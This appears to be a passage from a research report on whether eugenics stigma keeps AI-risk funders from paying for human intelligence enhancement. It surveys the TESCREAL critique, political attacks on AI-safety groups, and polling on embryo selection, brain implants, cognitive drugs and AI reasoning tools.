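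The lack of controversy is mildly encouraging for other funders, but it is weak evidence because the fund has not yet named the recipients. Until it does, critics can only object to the announcement, which is about eyeglasses and antibiotics.

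## Whether the eugenics association has hurt AI safety in government

If an enhancement grant caused a scandal, an AI-risk funder would probably worry most about the effect in government. Many of the things AI-safety groups want, such as limits on the most powerful systems, depend on legislators and officials believing their warnings. Two critics have published a detailed argument that the AI-safety movement descends from eugenics. People linked to the movement have come under attack in Washington several times since 2023, but the officials who attacked them complained about things other than eugenics.

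### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and Émile Torres, the philosopher who found Bostrom's 1996 email, wrote *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). They write that many companies treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle any intellectual task, as an obvious goal, and argue that the ideals behind this goal come from Anglo-American eugenics.

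Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The first was the movement that grew from Galton's idea, and it declined in the 1970s. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. Supporters of the second wave say they have nothing to do with the prejudices of the first, but Gebru and Torres doubt this.

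Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley developed the idea, writing in 1957 that the human species could "transcend itself". According to Globaia, he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

Gebru and Torres add six movements they consider closely related to transhumanism. Three of them (extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism) look forward to superhuman or posthuman minds, in some versions spreading through space. The others are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and the initials of all seven spell TESCREAL. Gebru and Torres point to the overlap in members and donors, and to a preoccupation with IQ that they trace to the first eugenicists. They also quote offensive remarks by leading figures and note support for Charles Murray's work.

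In the last step of their argument, Gebru and Torres place AI companies and AI-safety advocates in the same tradition. The companies promise a machine that will solve humanity's problems, while the advocates warn that it could kill everyone. Gebru and Torres see the promise and the warning as two versions of one story, since many who give the warning still think the benefits are worth pursuing. They argue that talk of extinction also helps the companies, which can present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for the harm their products already do, especially to marginalised groups.

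Gebru and Torres do not claim that everyone working on AGI holds these beliefs. They think the beliefs drive the race to build AGI through the people who lead and fund it. The wealthy supporters they name include Tallinn, Moskovitz and Buterin, alongside Thiel, Andreessen and Elon Musk. Moskovitz is not known to have paid for intelligence enhancement, so avoiding the subject has not protected him from this criticism, and an enhancement grant might make little difference to readers who already accept it. The grant could matter more to people who find the historical link between Galton and AI safety far-fetched, because anyone can see a connection between eugenics and paying for cleverer children without knowing that history.

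### Guilt by association, and the lumping together of opponents

Much of the argument is guilt by association. Huxley links transhumanism to organised eugenics, but an idea's origins don't show whether it is true or harmful now. Galton, who founded eugenics, also pioneered correlation and regression, which researchers now use to check whether an algorithm discriminates against Black applicants.

Other parts of the argument do not depend on the history. Gebru and Torres say that nobody can properly test AGI for safety, because engineers test a product against a defined purpose and a system meant to do everything has none. Their complaint about present attitudes also has some support, given who has attended events like Manifest.

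In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects that the label treats opponents as a single movement. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, whereas Andreessen wants to speed it up and thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. This difference matters a great deal to legislators. Brennan grants that the two men share assumptions that outsiders may not notice, such as that the future will soon become very strange, but Republicans and Democrats also share a belief in elections. Many people accept only some of the seven sets of ideas that the label covers, and an effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist. Brennan says little in response to the charge of eugenics.

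A harsher response, Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist*, accuses Gebru of lying by portraying men who have spent their careers warning about AGI as obsessed with building it. This accusation goes too far, because MIRI wrote in 2024 that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic and that it wanted humanity to build them once people knew how to do so safely. Still, hoping for a safe superintelligence someday is very different from trying to build one now, and legislators have to make decisions about what companies are currently doing.

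Torres quoted MIRI's statement in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, an October 2025 Truthdig article attacking Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Torres argues that the two want posthuman minds to replace our species, and calls this "digital eugenics". The evidence is mostly remarks Yudkowsky has made in conversations. In one, he questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children if parents could have transhuman ones, and compared doing so to deliberately having a severely disabled child. In another, he said he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other, but added that this was not the choice people face.

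Torres does not mention the authors' proposal to make people smarter with biotechnology, even though it is much closer to what most people mean by eugenics than the ideas Torres criticizes. So one of the fiercest attacks linking AI safety to eugenics did not depend on that proposal, and funders could not have prevented it by refusing grants for human enhancement.

### How far the argument reached policymakers

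No legislator or official appears to have publicly used the argument as a reason to oppose an AI-safety measure, though it has circulated near policymakers. The Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable gene editing, reposted the opening of Torres's article and the abstract of the 2024 paper. Tech Policy Press, an outlet for people who work on technology policy, published Torres's *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025). Brennan says that Scientific American and the Financial Times have run endorsements of the TESCREAL concept.

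AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, had good reason to bring up the eugenics association. In September 2025 it published *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper criticising longtermism and effective altruism. Loi and colleagues complain that these movements treat AGI as inevitable, although societies could choose not to build it. They also think the movements present guesswork as mathematics. For example, if 10 quadrillion people might live in the future, a policy that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 10 billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive. Loi and colleagues argue that such calculations let a speculative danger outweigh any violation of human rights today.

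Loi and colleagues' remaining complaint is about donors. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. They call this a direct channel of influence, but they do not show that Katz changed anything the senator did.

The paper doesn't mention eugenics or TESCREAL, although Gebru and Torres had published their argument 17 months earlier. Loi and colleagues may have thought the charge unfair, or too inflammatory for a policy paper. In any case, a funder could not have addressed any of their complaints by staying away from enhancement.

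### What officials complained about

The first well-known dispute came under the Biden administration. In March 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government, was expected to appoint Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to its new US AI Safety Institute. VentureBeat reported that month that NIST staff were threatening to resign over the appointment because they feared his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also said that the government had rushed his hiring.

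The story relied on at least two anonymous sources, so it is hard to know how many people objected. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, but understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive about measuring hypothetical risks. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, still appointed Christiano the institute's head of AI safety.

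Members of Congress had already complained about secrecy and favouritism at the institute. In December 2023 lawmakers from both parties on the House Science Committee criticised NIST for a lack of transparency and for failing to announce a competition for its planned research grants. They were concerned about a possible grant to RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism and technology billionaires.

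The institute was in more serious danger in February 2025, when the Trump administration began cutting the federal workforce. Fortune (2025) warned that the layoffs could destroy the institute because most of its staff were still on probation. Their probationary status made them vulnerable regardless of what anyone thought of effective altruism.

Later that year, the White House began to attack AI safety more directly. David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the AI company Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. By regulatory capture, Sacks meant scaring governments into passing rules that favour one company over its competitors. His core claim, according to Albergotti (2025) in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety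 concerns*, was that talk of AI safety is merely a commercial tactic. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained that effective altruists and the AI-safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and were angry about losing influence, according to Fortune (2025).

In November, Sacks turned to the donors, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning the public against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He named Moskovitz and relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces much of the money to a few donors, including Tallinn and Buterin, and considers Open Philanthropy by far the largest. As evidence, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans.

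The poll cannot show that donors caused the difference, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the fears the donors have promoted. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and benefits of AI. This attack came closest to the largest AI-risk funders, and Sacks was looking for ways to discredit them, but eugenics does not appear in Roytburg's account of it.

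The most damaging dispute, over how the military could use Anthropic's model Claude, began in February 2026. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and accused it of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" (reproduced in the EA Forum post *Department of War*). Donald Trump announced a ban on the company's tools across the government. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it had asked for only two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

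The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. He later complained that the company had built its own policy preferences into Claude (The Decoder, *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*). In March Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture but conceded that Anthropic's motives might be ideological (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). He objected in particular to making companies get Washington's permission to release models or sell chips.

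None of these recorded complaints was about eugenics or making people smarter, so the evidence doesn't show that enhancement in particular has harmed AI safety in government.

By 2024 some officials may have disliked effective altruism partly because of its quarrels over race without saying so, although the movement's most famous embarrassment was still Bankman-Fried's fraud. The people who attacked AI safety from the Trump administration were unlikely to object to enhancement. Sacks, for example, was an early PayPal executive who became a venture capitalist, and investors from the same circles have funded embryo companies. A Democratic administration might react differently, since disability and civil rights groups tend to have more influence there.

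### Conservatives who oppose transhumanism

An enhancement scandal might do more damage among religious and populist conservatives. Many of them detest transhumanism, and they have become useful allies for people who want to limit superintelligence.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is probably the most important. In September 2025 he told the National Conservatism Conference that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", according to *ICYMI* (2025), a release from his office. WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI* reported that he was far from the only speaker there to denounce transhumanism. Later that month Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill requiring developers to submit advanced AI systems for government testing. In October Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.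 The Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety group that Tallinn co-founded, organised the statement. Bannon's podcast once had a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen, who has interviewed Soares about the danger from AI. In September 2026 Allen argued against AI before a hard-right audience in Dallas (Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate*).

These conservatives mostly use "transhumanism" to attack the AI companies. Hawley's speech was largely about lost jobs, chatbots that harm children and the power of a small elite. But he also said that people are "creatures—not gods" and that their limits make them good, which is also an argument against engineering cleverer people. Yudkowsky and Soares's hope that a few genetically enhanced geniuses could guide the world safely to superintelligence might strike him as another elite project. They accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry, and want the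 enhanced people to start out visibly altruistic and to work within a well-designed institution. These safeguards would probably not reassure someone who thinks ordinary people should govern themselves.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist active in AI safety, has already faced this tension. At the same conference, he attacked the AI industry's transhumanist values and called for a halt to superintelligence. When he posted the speech on the EA Forum, a reader suggested that it would be manipulative to speak as if he shared the audience's fear of genetic engineering if he didn't. Miller replied that he opposes the kind of transhumanism in which machines replace people, but is comfortable with modest genetic selection for health or intelligence. His position is consistent, but many in that audience would probably reject such selection.

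Chuck Donovan, a former Reagan White House writer, responded to the Wall Street Journal article on smarter babies in The Washington Stand, a site run by the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group. He calls embryo selection for intelligence a form of positive eugenics and questions both its science and its price. His deeper objection is to what happens to the embryos that parents do not choose, which clinics may freeze, discard or donate to research. He also believes that parents should love a child unconditionally, whether the child becomes an astronaut or a bus driver.

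Benson-Tilsen's safeguards do not address this objection. Embryo selection would still leave unchosen embryos even if it were voluntary, cheap and open to everyone, and vouchers for genetic services would probably increase their number. Donovan was pleased that the Trump administration had so far not required taxpayers to fund IVF. He did not mention AI safety, so his article shows how a religious conservative judges enhancement, but not whether he would refuse to work with its supporters on AI.

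### The offer to disagree about enhancement

Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw that their proposal to enhance human intelligence might put off potential allies. They make the case for enhancement in If Anyone Builds It, but on the same page they tell readers who dislike the idea that "we can still shake hands with you on shutting down frontier AI development". They say people can argue later about whether enhancement "should be illegal or subsidized".

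The offer makes sense because Yudkowsky and Soares think enhancement could help only after the AI companies had stopped, so its supporters and opponents need the same first step. They also describe enhancement as only one of several plans that humanity should pursue after a halt, so an ally who rejects it can still accept everything they say about stopping AI.

Some conservatives have been willing to deal with them. The magazine The American Conservative interviewed Soares about the book. Its introduction to the interview, *TAC Right Now*, gives his argument that superintelligence would probably end humanity but doesn't mention enhancement. That doesn't show whether the interviewers knew about the proposal or what they thought of it. The offer would have passed a real test if conservatives had considered enhancement, rejected it and cooperated anyway, but it is unclear how many have done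 so.

Yudkowsky and Soares offered to set aside the disagreement about enhancement, but this did not win over Torres, who agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone and wants a permanent ban. Torres still calls them "no friends of humanity". However, this quarrel is mainly about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence, which the offer did not cover.

The offer is also easier to accept while enhancement is a plan for later. But the same page invites funders, researchers and policymakers who want to help with enhancement now to get in touch, and in 2026 Tallinn offered money for it although no halt was expected soon. Anyone who wanted to split conservatives from the AI-safety movement could point out that Tallinn, a co-founder of the group behind the superintelligence statement, is paying for enhancement.

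## Musk's "Hitler problem" and how stigma differs between genes, drugs, brain devices and AI tools

A donor who wants to make people smarter but fears the association with eugenics could pay for drugs, brain devices or software instead of genetics. Elon Musk may have made something like this choice. In June 2015 he told the blogger Tim Urban that he was staying out of human genetics because of "the Hitler Problem". Rich backers of technology rarely cite eugenics so openly as a reason for avoiding a field. The following year Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants. But surveys suggest that the public dislikes implants meant to make people smarter about as much as it dislikes genetic changes with the same aim.

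### Musk's explanation

According to MedCity News, Musk listed five things as a student that he thought would most affect humanity's future: the internet, sustainable energy, space exploration, AI and "reprogramming the human genetic code". By mid-2015 he had built companies around the first three and given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for AI safety research, but he had not pursued genetics.

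Musk told Urban that he did not know how to avoid the "Hitler problem", as Hitler had been "all about creating the Übermensch and genetic purity". In the fuller version of the exchange reposted by the blog Subrealism (2015), Musk said that geneticists had agreed not to reprogram human DNA, so anybody who tried would face "not a technical battle but a moral battle". Urban then urged him to set up a laboratory and bring in any interested geneticists. Musk did not think the science was hopeless, and said that reprogramming our DNA was the only way to solve many of the problems they were discussing.

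Those problems were mainly about ageing. Musk apparently expected people to think of Hitler if he changed human DNA for any purpose, even to help people live longer. Nothing in the exchange links his reluctance to Neuralink. Gizmodo reported that he has explained Neuralink by his hope for a "symbiosis" between humans and AI. The remark is good evidence that stigma helped to keep him out of genetics, but much weaker evidence that it led him to implants.

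Musk stayed out of genetics but was still accused of eugenics, so a donor's opinions can evidently attract the label without any grant. Marx (2023), in *Why Silicon Valley is bringing eugenics back*, linked him to eugenics through his remarks about birth rates. In a 2015 biography, Musk had said it was probably bad if each generation of smart people had fewer children. Eugenicists had the same worry a century earlier, although Marx acknowledges that Musk has not asked anyone else to have fewer children.

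### How the four routes compare

The routes differ in several ways that could affect how people react to them.

| | Genes | Drugs | Brain devices | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Yes | No | No | No |
| Consent | Parents decide for a future child | Adult users decide for themselves | Adult users decide for themselves | Users decide for themselves |
| Ranking people | Companies score embryos for valued traits | Little | Little | Little |
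| Loss of embryos | Usual in embryo selection, and likely in editing | None | None | None |
| Medical precedent | Screening for single-gene diseases | Treatment for attention disorders and narcolepsy | Cochlear implants, and implants for Parkinson's disease | Not needed, since people treat them as ordinary software |
| Reversible | No | Mostly | Partly, since removal needs surgery | Yes, though skills may fade |
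| Unequal access | Large, because IVF and testing are expensive | Smaller, because many are cheap | Large, because of the surgery | Smaller, though the best tools cost more |

Genetics does worst on almost every row, but the rows probably don't matter equally. Genetic Literacy Project (2024) quotes the Harvard bioethicist Glenn Cohen as saying that the historical evil of eugenics was that "it was forced on people". Voluntary choice answers that objection. The objection that embryo selection ranks people is harder to answer, because a company that sells IQ predictions for embryos has to rank potential children, whereas a drug company can sell a stimulant without deciding which people are better.

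The loss of embryos matters most to religious conservatives. In November 2025 the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative institute in Washington, published a YouGov poll it had commissioned of 1,100 Americans. The institute opposes embryo screening and complains in *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* that companies are "simply discarding embryos that don't make the cut". EPPC (2025) announced in its headline that four in five voters had "deep concerns", but the finding below was that they had "at least some concerns", which could include people who broadly approve. Drugs, brain devices and AI tools don't raise this objection.

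People expect unequal access to brain devices as well as to gene editing. In an AP-NORC poll of 1,067 adults reported by the Las Vegas Review-Journal, roughly three-quarters thought gene editing would probably be too expensive for the average person. When the Pew Research Center asked about brain chips that improve thinking, 57% expected them to widen the gap between richer and poorer Americans and 10% expected them to narrow it.

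### Preventing disease and raising intelligence

Pew asked about brain chips in a November 2021 survey of 10,260 American adults. Rainie, Funk and colleagues (2022), in *AI and Human Enhancement*, explain that they randomly assigned people to answer questions about either AI or enhancement. 13% thought it would be good for society if many people had chips that let them process information much faster, while 56% thought it would be bad. When asked about editing a baby's genes to greatly reduce the risk of serious disease, 30% called it a good idea and 30% a bad one (Science & Enterprise, 2022), while 39% were unsure.

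The two questions differed in purpose as well as technology, since one was about cleverness and the other about disease, so they don't establish that Americans fear chips more than genes. Three other surveys make the effect of purpose clearer. A 2018 Pew poll, described by Progress Educational Trust, covered editing babies' genes. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024) covered choosing embryos by polygenic score. *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* (Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, 2026) covered embryo testing.

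| Survey | Americans asked | Disease or disability | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2018 | 2,537 | 60% accepted gene editing to lower a baby's lifetime risk of serious disease | 80% rejected editing to make a baby more intelligent |
| Pew, 2021 | about half of 10,260 | 77% favoured chips to help paralysed people move | 13% thought chips for faster thinking would be good for society |
| Furrer and colleagues | 1,435 | 77% approved of choosing embryos by physical health | 37% approved of screening embryos for intelligence |
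| Awad and colleagues | 735 | 79% would test embryos for heart disease | 65% would test embryos for low IQ |

In every survey, support was higher for a medical purpose, and the difference was larger for chips than for genes. When Pew asked about raising intelligence, 80% rejected genetic editing in 2018, and 78% said in 2021 that they would not want a chip that improved their thinking. The first question was about what is acceptable and the second about what people want for themselves, so the similarity may be partly coincidence. A donor who moved from genes to implants with the same aim would hear less about Hitler but would probably not find the public much friendlier.

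The worry about eugenics also depends partly on what embryo screening is for, even when the embryos, test and clinic are the same. *Eugenics and polygenic embryo screening* (Barlevy, Furrer and colleagues, 2025) found that concern about eugenics was more strongly associated with disapproval of screening for traits such as height than with disapproval of screening for diseases. Interviews with 27 fertility specialists and 26 IVF patients suggested a similar pattern.

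The last row of the table stands out because nearly two-thirds of people would test for low IQ. Awad and colleagues think the wording may explain much of this, since they asked about avoiding low IQ, whereas earlier researchers had asked about selecting for high IQ. Parents can use the same score to avoid a low prediction or choose a high one, so companies and donors have a reason to prefer the medical-sounding description.

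### Approving and wanting to use

People who feel uneasy about a technology may still use it. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) tested this in a survey of 6,823 Americans, published in *Science*. They randomly assigned each person to questions about embryo screening, gene editing or a preparation course for the SAT, a US college entrance test. The course was the comparison, because parents already pay for such courses and few people find them sinister.

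The survey asked people to imagine that the service was free and would raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%, or about two more children in every hundred. For the two genetic services, it also asked them to assume that the procedure was safe and that they were already having IVF.

Even for such a small benefit, 38% said they were more likely than not to screen their embryos and 28% to edit their embryos' genes, compared with 68% for the SAT course. 58% had no moral objection to embryo screening, and 41% had none to editing. The moral question covered "medical and nonmedical traits" together, so these figures don't measure approval of selecting for intelligence alone. The lower figures for editing suggest that people distinguish between choosing among embryos and altering one, although editing also seems more dangerous at present.

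Open Philanthropy supported three of the survey's five authors, so its staff could have known by early 2023 that a large minority of Americans would use genetic selection to help a child get into college. The survey does not show how the public would feel about a foundation that paid to develop the technology.

Haining, Toh and colleagues (2025), in *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, asked 1,438 people in Singapore nearly the same questions, although the law there does not allow this kind of screening. Respondents rated their chance of using it at 57% on average, against 43% in America. Slightly more of them also called it morally wrong (20% against 17%), and far fewer said they were unsure. Moral disapproval is therefore a poor guide to demand. Willingness also varied within Singapore, from 70% among Malays to 40% among Indians. Most Malays are Muslim, yet *Human cognitive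 enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia*, a 2026 survey of Muslim students, found that 55% opposed embryo screening and about 20% supported it. The students were asked whether screening was acceptable, while the Singaporeans were asked whether they would use it to get a child into a good university.

Furrer and colleagues found a similar tension in their American sample. 72% approved of embryo screening, but 55% were very or extremely concerned that it would promote eugenics. These figures imply that at least 27% held both views. About 82% had at least some interest in using screening if they were already having IVF, and 30% would consider having IVF just to get it.

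To test how firm this approval was, they took a separate sample of 192 people. Half rated a list of 13 possible problems, including eugenics, before giving their opinion, and half saw the list afterwards. Approval was 71% among those who saw the problems last and 43% among those who saw them first. Disapproval was 10% and 14%, so most of the difference was in how many people were unsure. The sample was small, and it is unclear how much of the effect came from the mention of eugenics. But the result supports the warning in *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review of the field, that high approval may reflect first impressions. Bad publicity might make many people doubtful about enhancement without making them oppose it.

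Awad and colleagues asked 735 Americans whether they would test embryos. Another 732 saw genetic predictions for pairs of embryos and had to choose one. A raised chance of heart disease made an embryo 40 percentage points less likely to be chosen, compared with 32 points for low IQ and 19 for poor vision, which is a medical condition. The difference between medical and non-medical traits in the answers about testing mostly disappeared when people chose embryos, and 623 people in China chose in much the same way.

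The headline of the Uehiro Oxford Institute's press release for the study, *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, contradicts the release's own figures, in which 65% said they would test for low IQ. The release is more careful about the science, noting that the imaginary reports made every prediction look equally reliable, although predictions of intelligence are much weaker among siblings. Real parents might give IQ less weight if they understood this.

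### What people dislike about drugs, devices and AI tools

Most objections to genetic enhancement don't apply to drugs. Adults can choose to take them and can later stop, and their children don't inherit the effects. People object instead that taking the drugs is cheating and that once a few people take them, everyone will have to. Duke University has treated unauthorised use of prescription drugs for academic work as cheating since the early 2010s.

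The journal *Nature* polled its readers about cognitive drugs in 2008, and about 1,400 people in 60 countries replied. One in five had taken drugs such as methylphenidate to improve their concentration or memory without a medical need. About four in five thought that healthy adults should be free to do so, but a third said they would feel pressure to give the drugs to their children if other children at school were taking them. The readers chose whether to answer, and many were scientists, so the poll is weak evidence about the general public. But it suggests that people in research, whom AI-safety groups want to recruit, would not be very shocked by a grant for cognitive drugs.

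Brain devices raise fears about privacy and control as well as social pressure. According to Pew Research Center's *Public cautious about enhancing cognitive function using computer chip implants* (2022), 60% of Americans thought most people would feel pressure to get a chip if many others had one. About half expected hackers to get at people's information "a lot of the time", and about half expected the chips to cause unwanted changes to the brain that often. Only 24% thought the chips would improve decision-making, while 31% thought they would make it worse.

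Some of these fears seem easier to address than the fear of eugenics. In the same survey, 59% said that chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, and 53% said the same about chips that didn't require surgery. Engineers can work towards both, but nobody can change what governments did in the name of eugenics. But 63% thought that chips for faster thinking would be "meddling with nature", as did 81% of highly religious people. An off-switch would not address that objection, and the conservatives who distrust transhumanism would probably object to implants too.

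The worry about AI tools is that people who rely on them will lose the skills they no longer practise. After doctors in Poland became used to AI help with colonoscopies, they found precancerous growths in about 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before AI was introduced. Other things may also have changed over those months, so AI might not explain the whole drop. This objection matters especially to people who want humans to stay capable of checking AI. AI tools could support that goal by helping researchers find mistakes, but they could undermine it if researchers trust them without checking.

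AI tools also attract suspicion. Pew found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 18% were more excited than concerned. But few people would associate a program for comparing evidence with eugenics. Critics of a donor who funded one would be more likely to complain about jobs, bias or the power of technology companies.

### What AI-risk funders support

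The largest AI-risk funders have openly supported tools for human reasoning. Open Philanthropy made several grants to Ought, the nonprofit that developed the AI research assistant Elicit, and supported the forecasting site Metaculus. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation, an offshoot of the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had donated to, ran a fellowship for people building AI tools for human reasoning. These organisations rarely describe such work as intelligence enhancement, and many people wouldn't count it because users are no more intelligent once they stop using the tools.

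No large AI-risk funder appears to run a programme for cognitive drugs or for implants in healthy people. Funders' reluctance is therefore hard to explain by eugenics alone, since neither drugs nor implants have much connection with it. A funder might reasonably think that pharmaceutical companies and Neuralink's investors need no help, or that the gains are too small.

Benson-Tilsen has thought about these alternatives more than most advocates of genetics. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, he distinguishes a real gain in the ability to solve hard problems from effects such as staying awake longer, feeling happier or losing inhibitions. Much of what today's drugs do for healthy people belongs to the second group. He thinks Neuralink has a good commercial path, but he does not see how it will make far more connections with the brain, and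 he expects the surgery to deter many users.

He is a little more hopeful about software that helps groups than about software that helps individuals, and gives the example of filtering information so that people can reason together more efficiently and sanely. This may suit AI safety because much of the difficulty is getting researchers, companies and governments to agree on what the evidence shows. But such tools would not produce the exceptional individuals that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

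### What a donor gives up by avoiding genetics

The methods with the least stigma seem to offer small gains, while genetics might eventually offer very large ones. If a donor thinks that only people far more capable than today's best researchers could make AI safe, a slightly better search tool is no substitute for genetic enhancement.

This comparison makes genetics look better than it should, though, because it sets a possible future technology against products that exist now. The embryo selection that companies sell today carries the stigma but adds only a few IQ points. A donor would have to accept the embarrassment now for large gains that depend on further breakthroughs and on children growing up in time. AI tools can help adults this year, and their makers can test and improve them within weeks.

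Brain devices seem to be the worst option at the moment. They are about as unpopular as genetic methods for raising intelligence, and nobody has shown that they would raise it. Their advantage is that a company can spend years improving them for patients before anyone has to argue about enhancement, since 77% of Americans favour chips for paralysis and 64% favour them for mental decline in old age. Neuralink has started this way, with implants for paralysed people. Donors could do the same in genetics by funding work on infertility or inherited disease, as Open Philanthropy did with its grants for lab-grown eggs.

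### Whether embryo selection is losing its stigma

Companies now sell embryo selection for intelligence much more openly than they used to. The American company Nucleus Genomics put up posters across New York that read "Have your best baby", according to the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?*, and offers to screen for up to 2,000 traits, including IQ. A picture of its app in Noema's *Optimized Offspring* lists "IQ: +2 points" alongside a future child's height and eye colour, which makes intelligence look like an ordinary trait to select.

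Familiarity could change opinion. In the *Science* survey, Meyer and colleagues told some people that nine in ten parents used embryo screening and others that only one in ten did. Stated willingness to use it was about five percentage points higher in the first group. The effect was modest, but it came from a single sentence, and seeing friends use screening might have more influence. People under 35, the most likely customers, were also somewhat more willing than the whole sample (48% against 43%). Gene editing may also make embryo selection look moderate by comparison. Noema reports that Columbia University researchers announced in June 2026 that they had edited early human embryos.

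Meyer and colleagues point out that most Americans objected to IVF in a 1969 Harris poll, but more than 60% supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born. In their own survey, only 6% called IVF morally wrong. This precedent is encouraging for companies, but the benefit of IVF was easy to see, because a couple who had been unable to have a child now had a healthy one. An extra two or three IQ points are no larger than the ordinary error in an IQ test, so parents could never tell whether their child had gained them.

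Professional bodies now oppose polygenic screening more explicitly. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) concluded that it was not ready for clinical use, even for disease (ASRM, 2025). The society's ethics committee added that doctors should not use it to select non-medical traits, which the committee considers outside the scope of reproductive medicine (*Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)*, 2025). Britain, Germany and France ban polygenic selection, though loopholes remain (Live Science, 2026).

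Geneticists are divided, according to Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026). In 2026 a group of early-career researchers complained in *Early-career-researcher-led best practices for social science and behavioural genetics* that their field's response to the sale of IQ selection "remains muted". They wanted a united response that also addressed the field's eugenic past, according to the University of Oxford's *Early Career Researchers Propose Ethical Best Practices*. That history has become more pressing for them now that IQ selection is on sale.

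Writers with quite different politics have also continued the criticism. In December 2025 the conservative Heritage Foundation published *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), which urges Congress to act and argues that screening stigmatises disability and weakens unconditional love for children. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) accuses companies such as Herasight of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. In September 2026 the science writer Philip Ball used the word "eugenics" for a service that lets parents choose the embryo they find most genetically acceptable (Ball, 2026, *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'*).

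Nobody seems to have asked the public the same question in different years about selecting for intelligence, so it is impossible to say whether the stigma has fallen. The closest is Pew's question about editing genes to protect one's own baby from disease. In 2016, 48% wanted this and 50% did not, according to Jerz's Literacy Weblog, and in 2021 the public was still closely divided, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans are closely divided over editing a baby's genes*. Both polls came before the posters. Buying the service may well be becoming more acceptable to people already having IVF, but the doctors and scientists a foundation would need as partners have so far become less accepting of it.

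## How far stigma explains the missing money

No major AI-risk funder appears to have said publicly that it avoids funding intelligence enhancement because of eugenics. That explanation comes mostly from observers. A careful donor could have several other reasons not to fund it, some of which would be enough to prevent funding even if the stigma disappeared.

### What funders have said

Musk came closest to naming eugenics when he mentioned the "Hitler problem", but he was explaining why he had not gone into genetics himself, not why he would refuse anyone a grant.

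Good Ventures has explained its decisions more than most foundations, but Moskovitz's comments on its 2024 withdrawal were not about enhancement. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance staff, said that Good Ventures did not see itself as the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Those remarks did not mention enhancement either.

Habryka made the most specific claim, in a LessWrong comment that included every kind of intelligence enhancement in a long list of work he believed Open Philanthropy could not fund. He warned that he was partly speculating and more likely than usual to have details wrong. If he was right about every kind, the stigma of eugenics can't be the whole reason, because the restriction would also have excluded drugs and brain devices.

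A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund run by effective altruists, wrote in *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* that many funders are "too PR-sensitive to fund potentially controversial work". The manager did not name these funders or mention enhancement.

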